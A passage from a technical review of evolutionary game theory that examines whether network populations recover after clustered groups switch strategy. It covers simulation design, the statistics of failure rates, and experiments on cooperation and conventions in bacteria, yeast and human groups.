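Holme and colleagues then tested this explanation on scale-free networks of 20,000 players. Removing the links among a small number of hubs produced jumps between levels like those in the real networks. When they removed the links within a larger set of hubs, the jumps became so frequent that the separate levels blurred together. Linking all the top hubs to each other eliminated the jumps, although temporary spikes became larger. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of real networks, because they changed only the links among hubs.

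The coauthorship network probably differs in this respect. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2012) lists a genetic programming network of 2,809 scientists, apparently a fuller version of the one with 942. Well-connected scientists in it tend to work with each other. The network is also highly clustered. Its clustering coefficient (the average share of a person's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other) is 0.66, compared with 0.01 for the paper's simulated scale-free networks.

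Antonioni and Tomassini compared scale-free networks with artificial networks built to resemble social ones, all with 4,000 players and eight neighbours on average. Cooperation was about equally common in both kinds when payoffs accumulated and players used pairwise imitation. They attribute this to cooperating hubs spreading their strategy in scale-free networks, and to cooperators surviving in clusters and communities that resist defectors in social networks. If that is right, a population of coauthors can lose a hub and rebuild cooperation from the communities around it.

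The coauthorship study and Holme's differ in update rule, network and the size of the largest hubs, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. The update rule probably isn't the whole explanation, since some populations in the scale-free study failed to recover even under pairwise imitation. The structure around the hubs seems to matter at least as much. A direct test would run imitate-the-best on the coauthorship network and pairwise imitation on Holme's networks, with the same players switched under both rules.

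### Choosing whom to switch

When no formula identifies the most dangerous group, we can rank players by their position in the network and switch the highest-ranked ones. Yang, Benko and colleagues compared several such rankings in *Identification of influential invaders in evolutionary populations* (2019). They simulated the donation game in populations of 100 players whose networks changed over time. At each step, a newcomer copied the strategy of a player chosen according to fitness. The newcomer linked to that player with probability 0.6 and to each of that player's neighbours with probability q. A random player then left.

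Once a cooperative population had a stable network structure, Yang and colleagues turned between one and 50 players into defectors and waited until one strategy took over. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting and chose the defectors in five ways:

- at random
- by degree
- by betweenness, a measure of how often a player lies on the shortest paths between others
- by degree, with a bonus for being close to defectors already chosen
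- by degree, with a penalty for being close to them.

Under the weaker of two selection strengths, when there were few defectors, placing them by any of the four position rankings caused more collapses than placing them at random. With more defectors, the ranking that spread them out caused the most collapses, because each defector had more cooperators to exploit.

Under stronger selection, the ranking that kept defectors close together did best. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the network that strong selection produced, which had a few hubs and many players with hardly any links. Spreading the defectors out left some of them with few neighbors to exploit, while keeping them together put them near the well-connected core, where they could exploit many cooperators.

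This result doesn't show that being close together itself helped the defectors, because the players this ranking selected also had clearly more neighbours than the remaining cooperators. And the largest groups contained half the population, far too many to represent a rare mutant strategy.

Even the weaker selection strength was too strong to count as weak in the sense used for the earlier formulas. Yang and colleagues set fitness to (1 + δ) raised to the power of the accumulated payoff, with δ = 0.01, b = 10 and c = 10/3. A cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours earns a payoff of about 67, which nearly doubles its fitness. At the stronger setting, δ = 0.1, the same payoff multiplies fitness by more than 500.

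The best group to switch also depends on whether it is switching to defection or cooperation. A hub's payoff falls as its neighbours copy its defection, but rises as they copy its cooperation. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* describes how members of a cooperating cluster that takes over a hub in a population of defectors earn far more than anyone else and can spread their strategy quickly. It therefore makes sense to test the stability of defection by switching a hub together with its neighbours. When testing cooperation, switching several hubs that share few neighbours may do more damage.

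None of these experiments separates the effect of switching players who are linked to each other from the effect of switching players who have many links. To separate the two, we could switch a hub and its neighbours in one set of runs, and switch the same number of scattered players with similar degrees in another. If only the connected group causes a lasting change, the links inside it must be responsible.

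On a social network, it is also worth switching a whole community. When a hub and its neighbours switch, each neighbour may be linked to only one other member of the group, the hub. In the earlier example, this gives the group a cohesion of only 1/4, even though it contains all the hub's neighbours. Members of a tight community have most of their links to each other, so switching a community is a harder test for any resident strategy whose rivals do well together.

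## Judging whether recovery shows stability

Recovery from a clustered perturbation shows only that a simulated population can return after one kind of shock, under one update rule, within the observed time. Evolutionary stability is a broader claim because it covers every small enough group of mutants and has no time limit. How far recovery supports that claim depends on which features of the population returned to their original state and on whether the experiment could have detected a failure.

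### What can return

The overall share of a strategy is the easiest thing to measure, and Luthi and colleagues used it to judge recovery. But the share can recover even if the arrangement, meaning who plays which strategy, does not. Suppose 700 of 1,000 players cooperate before and after the shock, but 150 of the original cooperators now defect and 150 former defectors now cooperate. The share has recovered fully, although 300 players have changed strategy.

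Some of this reshuffling happens without any shock. *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* simulated a prisoner's dilemma until the share of cooperators levelled off, then tracked each player for another 10,000 steps. Some players always cooperated, some always defected and the rest kept switching. The switchers were the largest group over a wide range of payoffs, and on random networks they were sometimes almost the whole population. Even an undisturbed population would therefore fail a stability test that required the exact arrangement of strategies to return.

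Such a population can return to the set of arrangements it cycled through before the shock. Under simultaneous imitate-the-best updating, the cycle repeats exactly, so Holme and colleagues could compare the old cycle with the new one. When copying is random, we can record how often each player cooperates over a long period before the shock and again after it. If a community that always cooperated now always defects, the population has moved to a different set of arrangements, even if the overall share of cooperators is the same. Comparing two equally long periods in an undisturbed copy of the population shows how much difference to expect by chance.

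We can also check whether a re-formed cluster of cooperators is secure by comparing each member's payoff with those of its defecting neighbours. If no member has a defecting neighbour that earns more, none will switch. In the same prisoner's dilemma, where P = S = 0, a cooperator with 12 cooperating neighbours earns 12. At T = 1.5, a defector next to it earns more only if the defector has more than eight cooperating neighbours.

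In other populations, even the overall share of each strategy never settles. *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games* (2020) describes a regime in which the dominant strategy keeps changing across the whole system. A single measurement after a shock is then weak evidence of recovery, which has to mean that the shares fluctuate within the same range as before the shock.

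### A stable mixture without a stable strategy

*Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (Assaf and Mobilia, 2012) uses a snowdrift game in which either strategy can invade the other. Cooperators earn 1 from each other, but a defector earns 5 from a cooperator, so a rare defector can invade a population of cooperators. Defectors also earn 1 from each other, but a cooperator earns 9 from a defector, so a rare cooperator can invade a population of defectors. A well-mixed population returns to two thirds cooperators from any mixed starting point.

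In a hawk-dove game, the mixture recovers because neither strategy is stable. Luthi and colleagues found that their hawk-dove populations recovered easily, which is evidence that the mixture is stable, but not that hawks or doves are. In a coordination game, by contrast, the mixed equilibrium is unstable, and a well-mixed population moves away from it towards one convention or the other.

A prisoner's dilemma population may settle at a mixture with 73% cooperators. If it returns to that mixture after a group switches to defection, its recovery shows that cooperators can hold their share, but defectors remain. To test whether cooperation itself is stable, we would start with a population in which everyone cooperates, switch a group to defection and see whether the defectors disappear.

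A mixture of strategies that always recovers still won't last forever in a finite population without new mutations, because chance eventually eliminates one strategy. Assaf and Mobilia concluded that hubs make this happen much sooner under link dynamics, a rule that picks a random link between a cooperator and a defector and lets one replace the other. *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs* (2017) corrected this result with much larger simulations, showing that the average time until one strategy disappears under this rule grows exponentially with population size, as it does in a well-mixed population.

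Hubs shorten the time a quasi-equilibrium lasts under voter-model updating, in which a random individual adopts a neighbour's strategy. If the number of players with k neighbours falls as k^(−2.5), the logarithm of this time grows as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. A tenfold increase in population then multiplies the logarithm by about 4.6, instead of the 10 that proportional growth would give. The update rule therefore affects how long a quasi-equilibrium lasts even without a disturbance.

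### What the number of runs can show

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all recover is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with n recoveries, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Applied to simulations, it gives:

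| Runs, all of which recovered | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten recoveries are therefore compatible with a population that fails one time in four. Luthi and colleagues showed ten runs for each setting, but a count of all their runs would have been much more informative. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives 3/n as a shortcut for samples above 30. It also advises asking how long the patients were followed, which applies to simulated populations too.

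When some runs fail, the textbook formula for a confidence interval can be badly wrong. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example with a true rate of 0.5%, where a supposedly 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. For samples above 40, the paper recommends the Agresti–Coull interval, which at 95% confidence amounts to adding two failures and two successes before using the textbook formula. With 17 failures in 100 runs, the adjusted rate is 19/104, or 18.3%, and the interval runs from about 11% to 26%.

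In the hub experiments by Tomassini and colleagues, about a sixth of prisoner's dilemma populations failed to recover under pairwise imitation and a tenth under imitate-the-best. If each fraction comes from 100 runs, the intervals are 11–26% and 5–18%. Two rules with the same true failure rate would differ by at least this much about one time in seven, so the difference may be due to chance. If each fraction instead combines all three payoff settings, for a total of 300 runs, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the snowdrift game, the fractions were a third and a tenth, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

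The formulas assume independent runs. A hundred runs on one network can give a precise failure rate for that network, but they don't show how the rate varies between networks. If failure depends mostly on the network, we learn little more about networks in general from ten runs on each of ten networks than from one run on each. Antonioni and Tomassini avoided this problem by generating a new network for each of their 100 runs.

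### When cooperation rises after the shock

Cooperation rose in some coauthorship populations after a group switched strategy. If the switch caused the rise, the earlier state was unstable. Luthi and colleagues always switched players who used the majority strategy, so when most players were defectors, they turned a well-connected defector and its defecting neighbours into cooperators. A successful invasion by this group is a simpler explanation for a rise in cooperation than Luthi and colleagues' view that the network favours it. When most players were cooperators, the same procedure introduced defectors. The two kinds of run test different claims, so their results should be counted separately.

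Cooperation might also have risen without the switch, since it sometimes recovers very late under pairwise imitation. We could check this by running an undisturbed copy of each population. If cooperation rises in the copy too, the population had not yet settled. If it rises only in the disturbed population, the switch probably caused the rise, although repeated runs are needed to rule out chance. To show that the network favours cooperation, we would also need to introduce cooperators and defectors in groups of equal size and compare how often each causes a lasting change.

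### Errors in the design

Stopping a simulation too early can make a slow recovery look like a failure, or a slow invasion look like a recovery. Suppose a 3×3 block of mutants on a 100×100 grid grows by one row on every side every 200 steps. After 1,000 steps it is a 13×13 block, or 1.7% of the population. Someone looking only at the mutants' share might conclude that the resident strategy had recovered, although the mutants would take over by about step 10,000.

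Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, criticised Hauert's simulations for being too short. Hauert had run a 51×51 grid for 48 steps, to stop before the grid's finite size affected the result. Roca and colleagues found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps under rules with random copying, and used 10,000 themselves. They argued for measuring the effect of size by simulating larger populations, because short runs only add another error.

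Their criticism doesn't undermine the thresholds for imitate-the-best, which settles much faster. When each individual had eight neighbours, they confirmed Hauert's rule of thumb that the fate of a 3×3 block predicts the fate of the population. Under pairwise imitation, however, the outcome of coordination games depended on the initial share of cooperators, so no single small block could predict it.

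The runs were too short if doubling their length changes the failure rate. The stopping rule also has to suit the population. Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, treated a population of 1,000 as settled if no player's strategy changed during 150,000 individual updates. That works when everyone ends up with a fixed strategy, but a population in which many players keep switching would never meet the condition. For such populations, *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* checks the slope of the cooperators' share in successive windows of 1,000 generations.

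Updating all players at once can also produce patterns that disappear when players update one at a time. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, put one defector in the middle of a 99×99 grid of cooperators playing Nowak and May's game. Under simultaneous updating, cooperators and defectors formed changing patterns that were still there after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about 100 generations.

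Roca and colleagues later showed that such large differences are the exception, occurring mainly under imitate-the-best in a small range of snowdrift games and on the border between the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma. Under pairwise imitation, the rule used in the coauthorship network, the timing of updates made little difference, so simultaneous updating probably doesn't explain the recoveries there. The direction of the effect also varies. *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks* reports more cooperation when players update one at a time under a rule that copies in proportion to payoffs. Repeating the test with players updating in random order, counting N individual updates as one step, would show whether a recovery depends on simultaneous updating.

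A result from one network may depend on features that other networks lack. Roca and colleagues compared regular lattices with random networks of the same degree. The outcomes were similar with four neighbours, where the lattice has no triangles, but differed substantially with six or eight, where it has many. Their 2009 review, *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, shows that unequal degrees matter too. Under imitate-the-best, networks with hubs had more cooperation than networks of equal degree in the snowdrift game, but less in the stag hunt, a coordination game in which cooperating offers a higher payoff but is riskier. If failure rates differ more between networks than chance would explain, a single network can't support a general claim.

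Switching only players who use the majority strategy doesn't test switches in the other direction. A resident strategy that withstands one kind of mutant group may do so because few players were switched. Even a failure to recover doesn't show that the connections within the group mattered unless there is a control group of scattered players with similar degrees.

### Breaking links instead of switching strategies

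A population can also lose cooperation without anyone outside it switching a player's strategy. Antonioni and Tomassini tested this on their artificial social networks by occasionally moving a random player to another part of the network. The player dropped its links, except those to neighbours who had no other links, and formed the same number of new ones, mostly with the neighbours of its new neighbours.

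Less cooperation survived as players moved more often, from one move per 1,000 strategy updates to one per 50. The average number of neighbours stayed the same and the clustering coefficient remained above 0.30, so high clustering alone was not enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperators also had to keep the same neighbours long enough to form stable groups.

These results don't contradict the recoveries from strategy switches. A strategy switch leaves the network unchanged, so cooperators outside the switched group can spread back along their old links. Moving players breaks those links, and in these simulations the moves never stopped. A fairer comparison would be to rewire one group once, then keep the network fixed and check whether cooperation returns.

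The reason links change also matters. In the model by Pestelacci and colleagues, players tended to drop neighbours who had contributed little to their payoffs and to find new ones through neighbours they trusted. The more often players could do this, the more they cooperated. In one stag hunt, cooperation would need a majority to take over in a well-mixed population. Starting from a half-and-half mixture, about half the runs ended in cooperation when players rarely changed links, but cooperation took over when they changed links more often. A test that breaks links at random may therefore be too harsh for a population whose members choose their partners.

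### A test plan

Physicists have a similar test for networks of oscillators. In *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016) disturb m nodes at once and count how often the system returns to its cycle. They start the disturbances from several points in the cycle. Repeating the test for different values of m gives the critical number of nodes, at which the return rate falls to a chosen threshold. They chose the nodes at random and left other arrangements for later work. *Identifying nodal properties that are crucial for the dynamical robustness* (2018) compares nodes with different positions in the network by disturbing a small fraction of one type at a time.

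We can adapt this to the coordination game used throughout. Suppose we want to know whether convention A withstands connected groups of B players in social networks of 4,000 people with eight neighbours on average:

1. Generate 100 networks. Start with everyone playing A, and use average payoffs and pairwise imitation in random order.
2. Define recovery as the disappearance of B within 10,000 steps. Record separately the runs in which B takes over and those in which both conventions remain.
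3. Choose groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 people. Build each group outwards from a person with many, an average number or few neighbours.
4. Give each group one of two shapes. For a compact group, keep adding the neighbour with the most links into the group. For a loose one, add the neighbour with the fewest. Record the group's cohesion.
5. For every group, switch the same number of scattered people with matching degrees in a separate copy of the population.
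6. Extend the undecided runs to 20,000 steps, then repeat the whole test under a second update rule.

Testing four sizes, three positions and two shapes, with a control for each combination, requires 4,800 runs per update rule. If the starting population were a mixture, we would also need undisturbed copies and switches at several points in its cycle.

The result is a failure curve, which gives the failure rate for each group size. For compact groups built around well-connected people, it might look like this, with invented numbers:

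| People switched | Failures in 100 runs, compact group | 95% interval | Failures in 100 runs, scattered control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0–3% | 0 | 0–3% |
| 10 | 4 | 1–10% | 0 | 0–3% |
| 20 | 17 | 11–26% | 0 | 0–3% |
| 40 | 62 | 52–71% | 3 | 1–9% |

Since the scattered people have the same degrees as the connected group, the difference between the two failure rates suggests that connections within the group matter. If we call A vulnerable when at least 10% of runs fail, the smallest group in this table that makes A vulnerable has 20 people. A group of ten might also do so, because the interval for its failure rate extends to about 10%.

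The curves for different shapes and positions should stay separate because averaging them can hide frequent failures in one combination. If compact groups of 40 around well-connected people caused failure 62% of the time and the other five combinations of shape and position never did, the average for groups of 40 would be only about 10%. *Recovery time after localized perturbations in complex dynamical networks* (2017) covers both recovery time and the probability of return. Here, if larger groups take longer to recover from, some of the undecided runs may just need more time.

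When many combinations are tested, the measured failure rate of the worst one tends to be too high, because chance helped make it the worst. It should therefore be tested again on new networks, and so should any combination claimed to be safe. If compact groups of five caused no failures on 300 new networks, the failure rate for groups built that way would be at most about 1%.

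## Checking the theory against experiments with bacteria and people

A full laboratory test of the clustered perturbation would compare grouped mutants with scattered ones and let them all reproduce or revise their strategy as usual. None of the experiments described here meets both conditions. The closest ones either introduce groups without a scattered control, or compare grouped and scattered individuals who do not reproduce or revise their strategy in the usual way.

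### Bacteria that poison their competitors

Some strains of *E. coli* produce colicins, toxins that kill related bacteria but not the strain that makes them. Making the toxins slows the producers' growth. In 1981, Chao and Levin mixed producers with sensitive bacteria in shaken liquid, where cells meet at random, and in soft agar, a gel that holds them in place. In liquid, producers spread only if they started above about 2% of the population. In agar, they spread even when they started at one in a million.

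The results differ because of who gets the nutrients that dead bacteria leave behind. In liquid, those nutrients mix, so the surviving sensitive bacteria benefit from the killing as much as the producers do. In agar, each colony descends from a single cell, and a producer colony's toxin clears a zone around it. The colony gets the nutrients in that zone, which more than makes up for its slower growth.

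So a barrier that exists in a mixed population can almost disappear when interactions are local. But Chao and Levin compared two habitats rather than two arrangements of the same mutants. The producers' groups grew from scattered single cells, and the agar also changed how toxin and nutrients spread.

More clustering isn't always better for producers. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* reports that their advantage shrinks when each strain occupies its own area. The likely reason, given in *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology*, is that killing may then happen only along the boundary, while mixing lets producers reach more victims. Defectors in the prisoner's dilemma also benefit from mixing.

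Mutants that resist a toxin without making it can undermine toxin production. They are protected without the burden of making the toxin, so the producers are the cooperators here. In 2010, Le Gac and Doebeli let toxin-producing *E. coli* evolve in viscous and non-viscous media. Resistant non-producers became common in every non-viscous population but appeared in only a few viscous ones, and at low frequency.

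Gelimson, Cremer and Frey (2013), in *Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation*, cite Le Gac and Doebeli's work as evidence that clusters can maintain cooperation, which overstates its findings. When Le Gac and Doebeli competed the mutants directly against producers, they found that viscosity, as they had imposed it, did not favour cooperation. The mutants were rare in the viscous medium, but perhaps only because they arose or spread more slowly there.

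Simulations by Gelimson and colleagues suggest one reason real clusters may protect cooperators less than the grid models predict. On a square grid with no movement, cooperators survived if the cost of cooperating was below about 16% of the benefit. That limit fell steeply when individuals swapped places with their neighbours even a few times in a lifetime, because swapping carries free riders into the clusters.

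### Planting patches of killer yeast

Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2021), in *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model*, came closer to testing what happens when a connected group switches strategy. They engineered two strains of yeast that kill each other with different toxins and controlled the amount of toxin by adding galactose or copper. Each strain does best where it is already common, as in a coordination game.

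In a mixed culture, their model gives the rate of change of the invader's share f as

f(1 − f)[r₁f − r₂(1 − f)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the killing strengths of the invader and the resident. The invader gains ground only if f is above r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is the invasion barrier. An invader that kills three times as effectively faces a barrier of 25%, the same as convention B in the coordination game used here.

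Giometto and colleagues measured how strongly each strain killed yeast that made no toxin, then used the results to predict contests between the two killer strains. The predicted barriers matched the observed ones at every toxin level. When cultures started very close to the barrier, either strain could win.

They then spread a lawn of a weaker killer strain over agar plates and placed droplets of a stronger one on it, varying the volume. Every 48 hours they pressed the yeast onto a cloth and from there onto a fresh plate, which renewed the nutrients but kept the yeast in the same arrangement. Over 13 transfers, every patch that began smaller than about 12 mm², a circle roughly 4 mm across, died out. All but one of the larger patches survived and eventually expanded. When neither the patch strain nor the lawn strain produced toxin, the patches kept their size.

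This is good evidence that a planted group can need a minimum size to invade. A small patch has a long edge relative to its area, so the residents' toxin can reach most of it. Many of the successful patches shrank before they grew, so they could have looked like failures in an experiment that ended after the first few transfers.

The exception was a large patch that shrank steadily. Its cells turned out to kill less effectively than the original strain. In another patch, residents that had become resistant to the invader's toxin regained some of the lost area. A patch's starting size therefore predicts its fate only if neither strain changes.

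The droplet experiment varied group size but didn't compare different arrangements of the same number of cells. In a separate experiment, Giometto and colleagues mixed two killer strains evenly over agar, and the outcome again depended on the starting share. But the resident strain in that experiment was different and stronger, so the two experiments don't show how many scattered cells would match a 12 mm² patch.

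### Cooperation on fixed networks

The prediction that researchers have tested most directly in people is the b/c > k rule for the donation game, derived earlier for death-birth updating. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, placed players on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. In every round, a player either did nothing or gave up 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour b points. Players then saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

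The first experiment had 109 students in 13 sessions of about eight people, with b/c = 6, k = 2 and 50 rounds. When players kept their positions on the ring, cooperation stayed high and showed no significant trend. When the experimenters reshuffled positions before every round, cooperation declined, and in the second half it was significantly lower than with fixed positions.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for 48 sessions, each with about 24 people and 15 rounds. It covered all nine combinations of b/c and k from the values 2, 4 and 6. Three combinations satisfy the rule: a ratio of 4 or 6 with two neighbours, and a ratio of 6 with four. In those three, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game, while in the other six it kept falling. This difference remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, so it did not arise simply because people cooperate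 more when cooperation is worth more. Reshuffling people's positions made cooperation decline even where the rule was satisfied.

The rule is exact only for large populations, and groups of 24 are small. For randomly placed cooperators, Chen and colleagues' formula for finite populations gives a critical ratio of 2.2 with two neighbours and 5.5 with four. All three combinations still pass at the average group size, but the last passes only narrowly and would fail in a session of 20 people or fewer.

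Clusters of cooperators formed on their own in these networks. Rand and colleagues measured clustering as the share of cooperators among the average cooperator's neighbors minus the share among the average defector's neighbors. The difference was clearly above zero when b/c exceeded k, and not significantly different from zero otherwise. The experiment therefore supports the idea that clustering sustains cooperation once many people cooperate. It doesn't test whether a few cooperators could invade a population of defectors, because players chose freely and many cooperated in the first round.

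Other experiments had found that fixed networks made no difference. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes the largest. In it, 625 people played on a 25×25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network where each person had between two and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. On both networks, cooperation fell from about 60% to 40% and then drifted towards 30%. In a phase with reshuffled neighbours, cooperation was low from the start.

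Rand and colleagues argue that the theory predicts most of the negative results, because the games did not satisfy the rule. For a prisoner's dilemma without a separate cost and benefit, the equivalent of b/c is (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). The comparison includes *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), which used the same payoffs as Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues but gave each player eight neighbours. It also includes *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), in which 24 people at a time could contribute to shared pools on five different networks.

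| Experiment | b/c or its equivalent | Neighbours | Did the fixed network support cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, in the laboratory | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Only when b/c > k |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No difference between networks |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.67 | 4 | No |

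The last row is hard to reconcile with the theory, because cooperation declined even though 5.67 is above 4. Rand and colleagues reasonably object that there was only one population on each network, and that the players were high-school students, who may have experimented more. The same people also played the two phases in sequence, so what they learned in the fixed phase could have lowered cooperation in the reshuffled one. Still, a grid of 625 people had plenty of room for clusters, and the result suggests that satisfying b/c > k is not enough by itself to keep people cooperating.

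### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Most update rules in this theory assume that individuals copy neighbours who earn more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed players their neighbours' payoffs and found that payoff differences did not predict what players did next. Players responded to their neighbours' actions instead. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected showed no such tendency or, if anything, the opposite one. If people behave like this, a cluster's higher earnings matter little, because its neighbours do not respond to them.

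People also switch to strategies that none of their neighbours use, which no copying rule allows. In the sessions of Rand and colleagues where b/c was at most k, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1% of the time. When b/c was above k, they did so 5.1% of the time. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation about 16% of the time in both cases. Such switches act like mutations and break clusters up from the inside. At a rate of 5.1%, the theoretical threshold for b/c rises from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four.

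So the success of b/c > k in Rand's experiments doesn't establish that players were imitating. Rand and colleagues suggest that players may instead have been willing to cooperate as long as they didn't lose by it. A cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour makes a net gain exactly when b/c > k, so such players would produce the same threshold without comparing themselves with anyone.

In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) inferred how people revise their choices from 400 players, in 15 groups on a fixed grid and ten with changing neighbours. People updated their choices consistently across the two settings, and the way they did so did not promote cooperation. It is therefore doubtful that the thresholds calculated for imitate-the-best or pairwise imitation apply to human groups, at least in the prisoner's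 dilemma.

Best response may describe people better when they are coordinating on a convention. In an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018), pairs of people tried to agree on a name. About 80% of choices matched a simple rule in which people use the name they have met most often in their last dozen or so encounters. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a rule that predicts no change will usually be right once a convention is in place.

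### Committed minorities

That experiment was mainly meant to find out how large a minority has to be to overturn a convention. Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people and assigned them to ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

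Confederates of the experimenters then began to use a different name and kept using it until the end. They made up between 15% and 35% of a group:

| Confederates' share of the group | Groups | Outcome among the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 21% | 5 | On average, 6% used the new name by the final round |
| 25% to 31% | 5 | A majority adopted the new name in every group, and between 72% and 100% in the end |

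In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success. The contrast is striking for a sample of ten groups, but Centola and colleagues don't regard 25% as a universal tipping point. In their simulations, it rises as people remember more encounters, reaching about 40% when they remember 100. It falls below 10% if the new convention has twice the payoff of the old one.

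The invasion barrier in the naming game was 50% because both names gave players the same payoff. Ordinary mutants with a share of 25% would have met the old name three times out of four and gone back to it. The confederates won with a share of 25%, well below the barrier, because they never revised their choice. That share is unrelated to the 25% invasion barrier in the running example.

If a quarter of the people you meet use the new name, the chance that it makes up a majority of your last 12 encounters is about 1.4%. Members who have such a run adopt the new name for a while, which makes similar runs more likely for others. These converts usually return to the old name, but the confederates never do, so such runs keep occurring. In the model, even a tiny committed minority eventually wins, though below the tipping point the old convention can last for an extremely long time as a quasi-equilibrium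 rather than a stable state.

The confederates also did not form a cluster. Everyone could meet everyone else, so their position made no difference. Centola and colleagues also simulated sparse random networks, where the tipping point was slightly lower but stayed above 20% with ten neighbours per person. They did not put the committed members next to each other. A test of invasion by a group needs mutants who can change back and who depend on one another for support, but the confederates could not change back and did not need one another's support.

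Later studies have mostly kept the committed minority and varied the conditions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that earlier research typically put the tipping point at 20–30%, with clustering and memory among the factors that matter. *Indirect tipping* (2026) replaced people with AI agents and estimated the critical share for large populations where an agent's position in the network doesn't matter. Among agents running on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a committed 3% could replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A population therefore can't be described by a single tipping point, because the share needed depends on the direction of change. The two conventions in the coordination game have the same kind of asymmetry.

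### Grouped and scattered minorities compared

Suri and Watts made a limited comparison between a grouped minority and a scattered one of the same size. In some of their sessions, a computer played four of the 24 positions and contributed the full amount in every round. These four were either spread out so that nearly every human player had exactly one of them as a neighbour, or placed in two adjacent pairs.

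Pairing the fixed cooperators didn't help cooperation spread. People next to two of them contributed more than people next to none, but less than people next to one, perhaps because they were free riding on so much generosity. People two steps away from a pair contributed slightly less than those in the same positions when everyone was human.

This counts against the idea that a group of cooperators automatically leads its neighbours to cooperate, but it is a weak test of the theory about clusters. The fixed cooperators could not switch to defection, so the support they gave each other had no effect on whether they kept cooperating. Each had only one other fixed cooperator among its five neighbours, a cohesion of 1/5. The ratio of 2.67 was well below the number of neighbours, and players didn't see what their neighbours earned. The two arrangements also ran as separate series of sessions,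 weeks apart.

A more recent experiment grouped people who were free to change their minds. In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues asked 456 students, in 16 groups of about 28, to give their opinions on three political and commercial questions on a scale from 1 to 99. For each question, an algorithm picked seven members of each group whose opinions were similar to each other but far from the mainstream. Everyone saw the opinions of five others and could revise their own, three times in all.

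In half the groups, three of the five people each minority member first saw also belonged to the minority. In the rest, the five were chosen without regard to minority membership, so a minority member would see about one other minority member on average. In some groups, people also saw opinions close to their own, but Wu and colleagues estimated the effect of grouping separately.

Grouped minorities drifted towards the majority more slowly than scattered ones, and they pulled the majority slightly towards their own position. The evidence for the slower drift is fairly strong. The effect on the majority is less certain, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21 and a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.40. The minority did not reverse the majority's opinion in any condition.

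This is the clearest evidence here that links within a minority help it last in human groups, but opinions are not strategies in a game. Nobody earned more by agreeing with a neighbour, and three rounds are too few to tell whether the minority would have survived. Seven people out of 28 is also a large share for a group of mutants.

The naming game could provide a stricter test. Experimenters can't switch people's strategies as they can in a simulation, but they could let a few people settle on a name among themselves and then introduce them into a network that uses another name. The newcomers would be neighbours in some networks and scattered in others. Everyone would earn money by matching and be free to change names.
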